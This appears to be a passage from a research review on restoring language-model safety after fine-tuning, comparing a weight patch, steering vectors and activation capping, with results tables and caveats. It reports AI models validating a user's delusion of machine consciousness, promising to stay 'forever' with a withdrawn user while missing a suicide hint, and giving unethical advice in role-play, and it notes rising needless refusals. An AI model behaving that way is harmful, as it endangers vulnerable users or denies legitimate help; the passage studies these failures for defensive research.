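| Qwen3-1.7B (4 versions) | 64.0 / 64.7 / 68.2 | 62.3 / 60.1 / 69.0 | 46.4 / 26.3 / 24.4 | 31.2 / 22.0 / 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 versions) | 64.6 / 66.0 / 67.2 | 74.9 / 66.6 / 70.5 | 35.1 / 31.3 / 26.9 | 36.5 / 23.1 / 24.7 |
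| Qwen3.5-27B (4 versions) | 55.0 / 52.7 / 58.3 | 66.5 / 66.6 / 69.6 | 44.6 / 41.1 / 33.5 | 51.4 / 43.0 / 40.5 |

With the patch, all four groups resisted harmful requests better than the original instruct model. In two of them, fine-tuning hadn't lowered average resistance, so the patch added protection rather than restoring it. The patch also increased needless refusals in every group, with the largest increase in the largest model. It restored almost none of the general ability lost in fine-tuning.

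The patch's effect varied widely between versions, which the averages don't show. The same patch raised one Llama-3.2-1B version's average over the four columns by 6.5 points and lowered three others' by 1.1 to 2.0. Some of the loss came from the choice of harmless prompts. The researchers had included prompts that look dangerous but aren't, and subtracting those may have pushed the patched models away from answering such prompts. When they used ordinary instructions instead, two versions that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests became less likely to do so. But in one of them, the gain in resisting harmful requests shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

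Han and Takahashi also compared the patch with two existing methods on the Llama-3.2-1B versions:

| Method | Resists harmful requests | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA, which adds a full set of weight changes | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock, which steers activations at run time | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

This doesn't show that editing is generally better than steering, because each method ran at one fixed strength and SafetyLock's may have been too high for these models.

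The size of the gains is uncertain too. Three language models judged every reply, and the majority set its label. All three agreed on only 22.4% of replies, and with a single judge the patch could appear to make some groups less safe. Some replies that the majority labelled as harmful compliance began with a refusal. Han and Takahashi therefore say the figures show a direction, not an exact amount.

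They used fixed benchmark prompts and left attackers who adapt to the patched model for later work, so their results show starting safety, not how quickly it declines. The patch may help less in late turns because its effect scales with what the layer already writes along *v*. If a layer writes 2.0 along *v* at turn 1, the patch adds 0.4. If the conversation has reduced this to 0.5 by turn 5, the patch adds only 0.1, when a larger correction is needed. Measuring the projection at each turn, with and without the patch, would test this.

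### Steering only when the model drifts

Ordinary steering adds the same vector regardless of how strong the model's own signal is. Banerjee and colleagues built such a vector from examples of an assistant answering unsafe questions safely, and added it to one layer of the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of harmful replies fell on five of six sets of questions, in one case from 49.1% to 23.6%, but rose from 43.0% to 45.6% on a set about technology. A second step, which lowers the probability of words favoured by a model trained on harmful answers, was more effective. With both steps, the share fell to between 1.1% and 6.1% on all six sets. The tests used direct questions rather than conversations.

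A vector added at every token also pushes on states that were already safe, which may explain part of the cost in needless refusals and lost ability. Activation capping, the method of Lu and colleagues, avoids this by acting only when the model's projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\bigl(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\bigr)$$

Here *h* is the residual-stream vector, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets denote the projection of *h* on *v*. If τ is 3 and the projection is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2*v*, which raises the projection to 3. The method therefore sets a lower limit on the projection here, despite its name.

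To choose τ, Lu and colleagues recorded the projections of 912,000 replies, which the model gave either as itself or while playing other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They add that the average default reply falls at about the same point. This is odd because the default character lies near the top of the axis, where most replies should be below it. If they counted percentiles from the top, the floor would affect most of the recorded replies, including many ordinary ones, and capping would be much less selective than "25th percentile" suggests.

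The method was useful only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the second half of the network. The method reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on the role-play prompts from the study's tests of ordinary steering.

Most of these prompts drew harmful replies without steering, so even after a 60% relative reduction, between 26% and 35% of the prompts would still do so.

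Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly. These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Lu and colleagues picked the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test. The four ability tests also don't measure needless refusals or the quality of fiction. Capping could make either worse, since it holds a model close to its usual character and a novelist may want it to sound like someone else.

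### Replaying conversations with the cap on

Lu and colleagues measured the 60% reduction on prompts that assigned a character, not on long conversations. For conversations, they offer case studies in which they took conversations that had gone wrong, sent the same user messages in the same order, and let the capped model write new replies.

In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. The uncapped model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, a user confided a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The uncapped model promised "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped model offered support and suggested contacting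 others.

A third conversation began with an instruction to play a broker of inside information. The uncapped model gave unethical advice at first. When the user moved to ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the model's projection returned to the normal range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. The capped model accepted the role from the start but refused the harmful requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. The uncapped runs show that safety can recover during a conversation without intervention, so a tester can't credit every late refusal to the cap.

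Holding the user's messages fixed keeps the comparison simple, and Lu and colleagues report that it did not badly disrupt the conversations. But a real user would have responded to the new replies. The person who withdrew from others did so while the model encouraged it, and might have stopped if the model had suggested calling a friend. In that case the replay is a harder test for the model than real use. The replay is too easy a test when the user is determined to get harmful help, because a fixed script can't adapt to the model's replies.

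The researchers also chose conversations that had already gone badly. Some of these might have gone better on a second run even without the cap, because a model's replies vary from run to run. Replaying each conversation several times without the cap would show how often that happens.

In these replays, the reply at turn 8 may be safe because the cap corrected the model's state at that turn, or because the capped replies at turns 1 to 7 left a safer transcript to continue from. Researchers could separate these effects by starting the cap at turn 8 on the original transcript, and by removing it at turn 8 after seven capped replies. If the safe reply depends mainly on the earlier capped replies, a developer would have to switch the cap on before signs of trouble appeared.

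Sun and colleagues used steering to change how many turns Gemma and Llama held their side of a debate, but they were measuring sycophancy, and the user's messages followed a script. A comparable test of capping would let a simulated user respond freely to the capped and uncapped versions in a few hundred conversations each, and record the turn of the first unsafe reply, the first unreadable reply and the first needless refusal.
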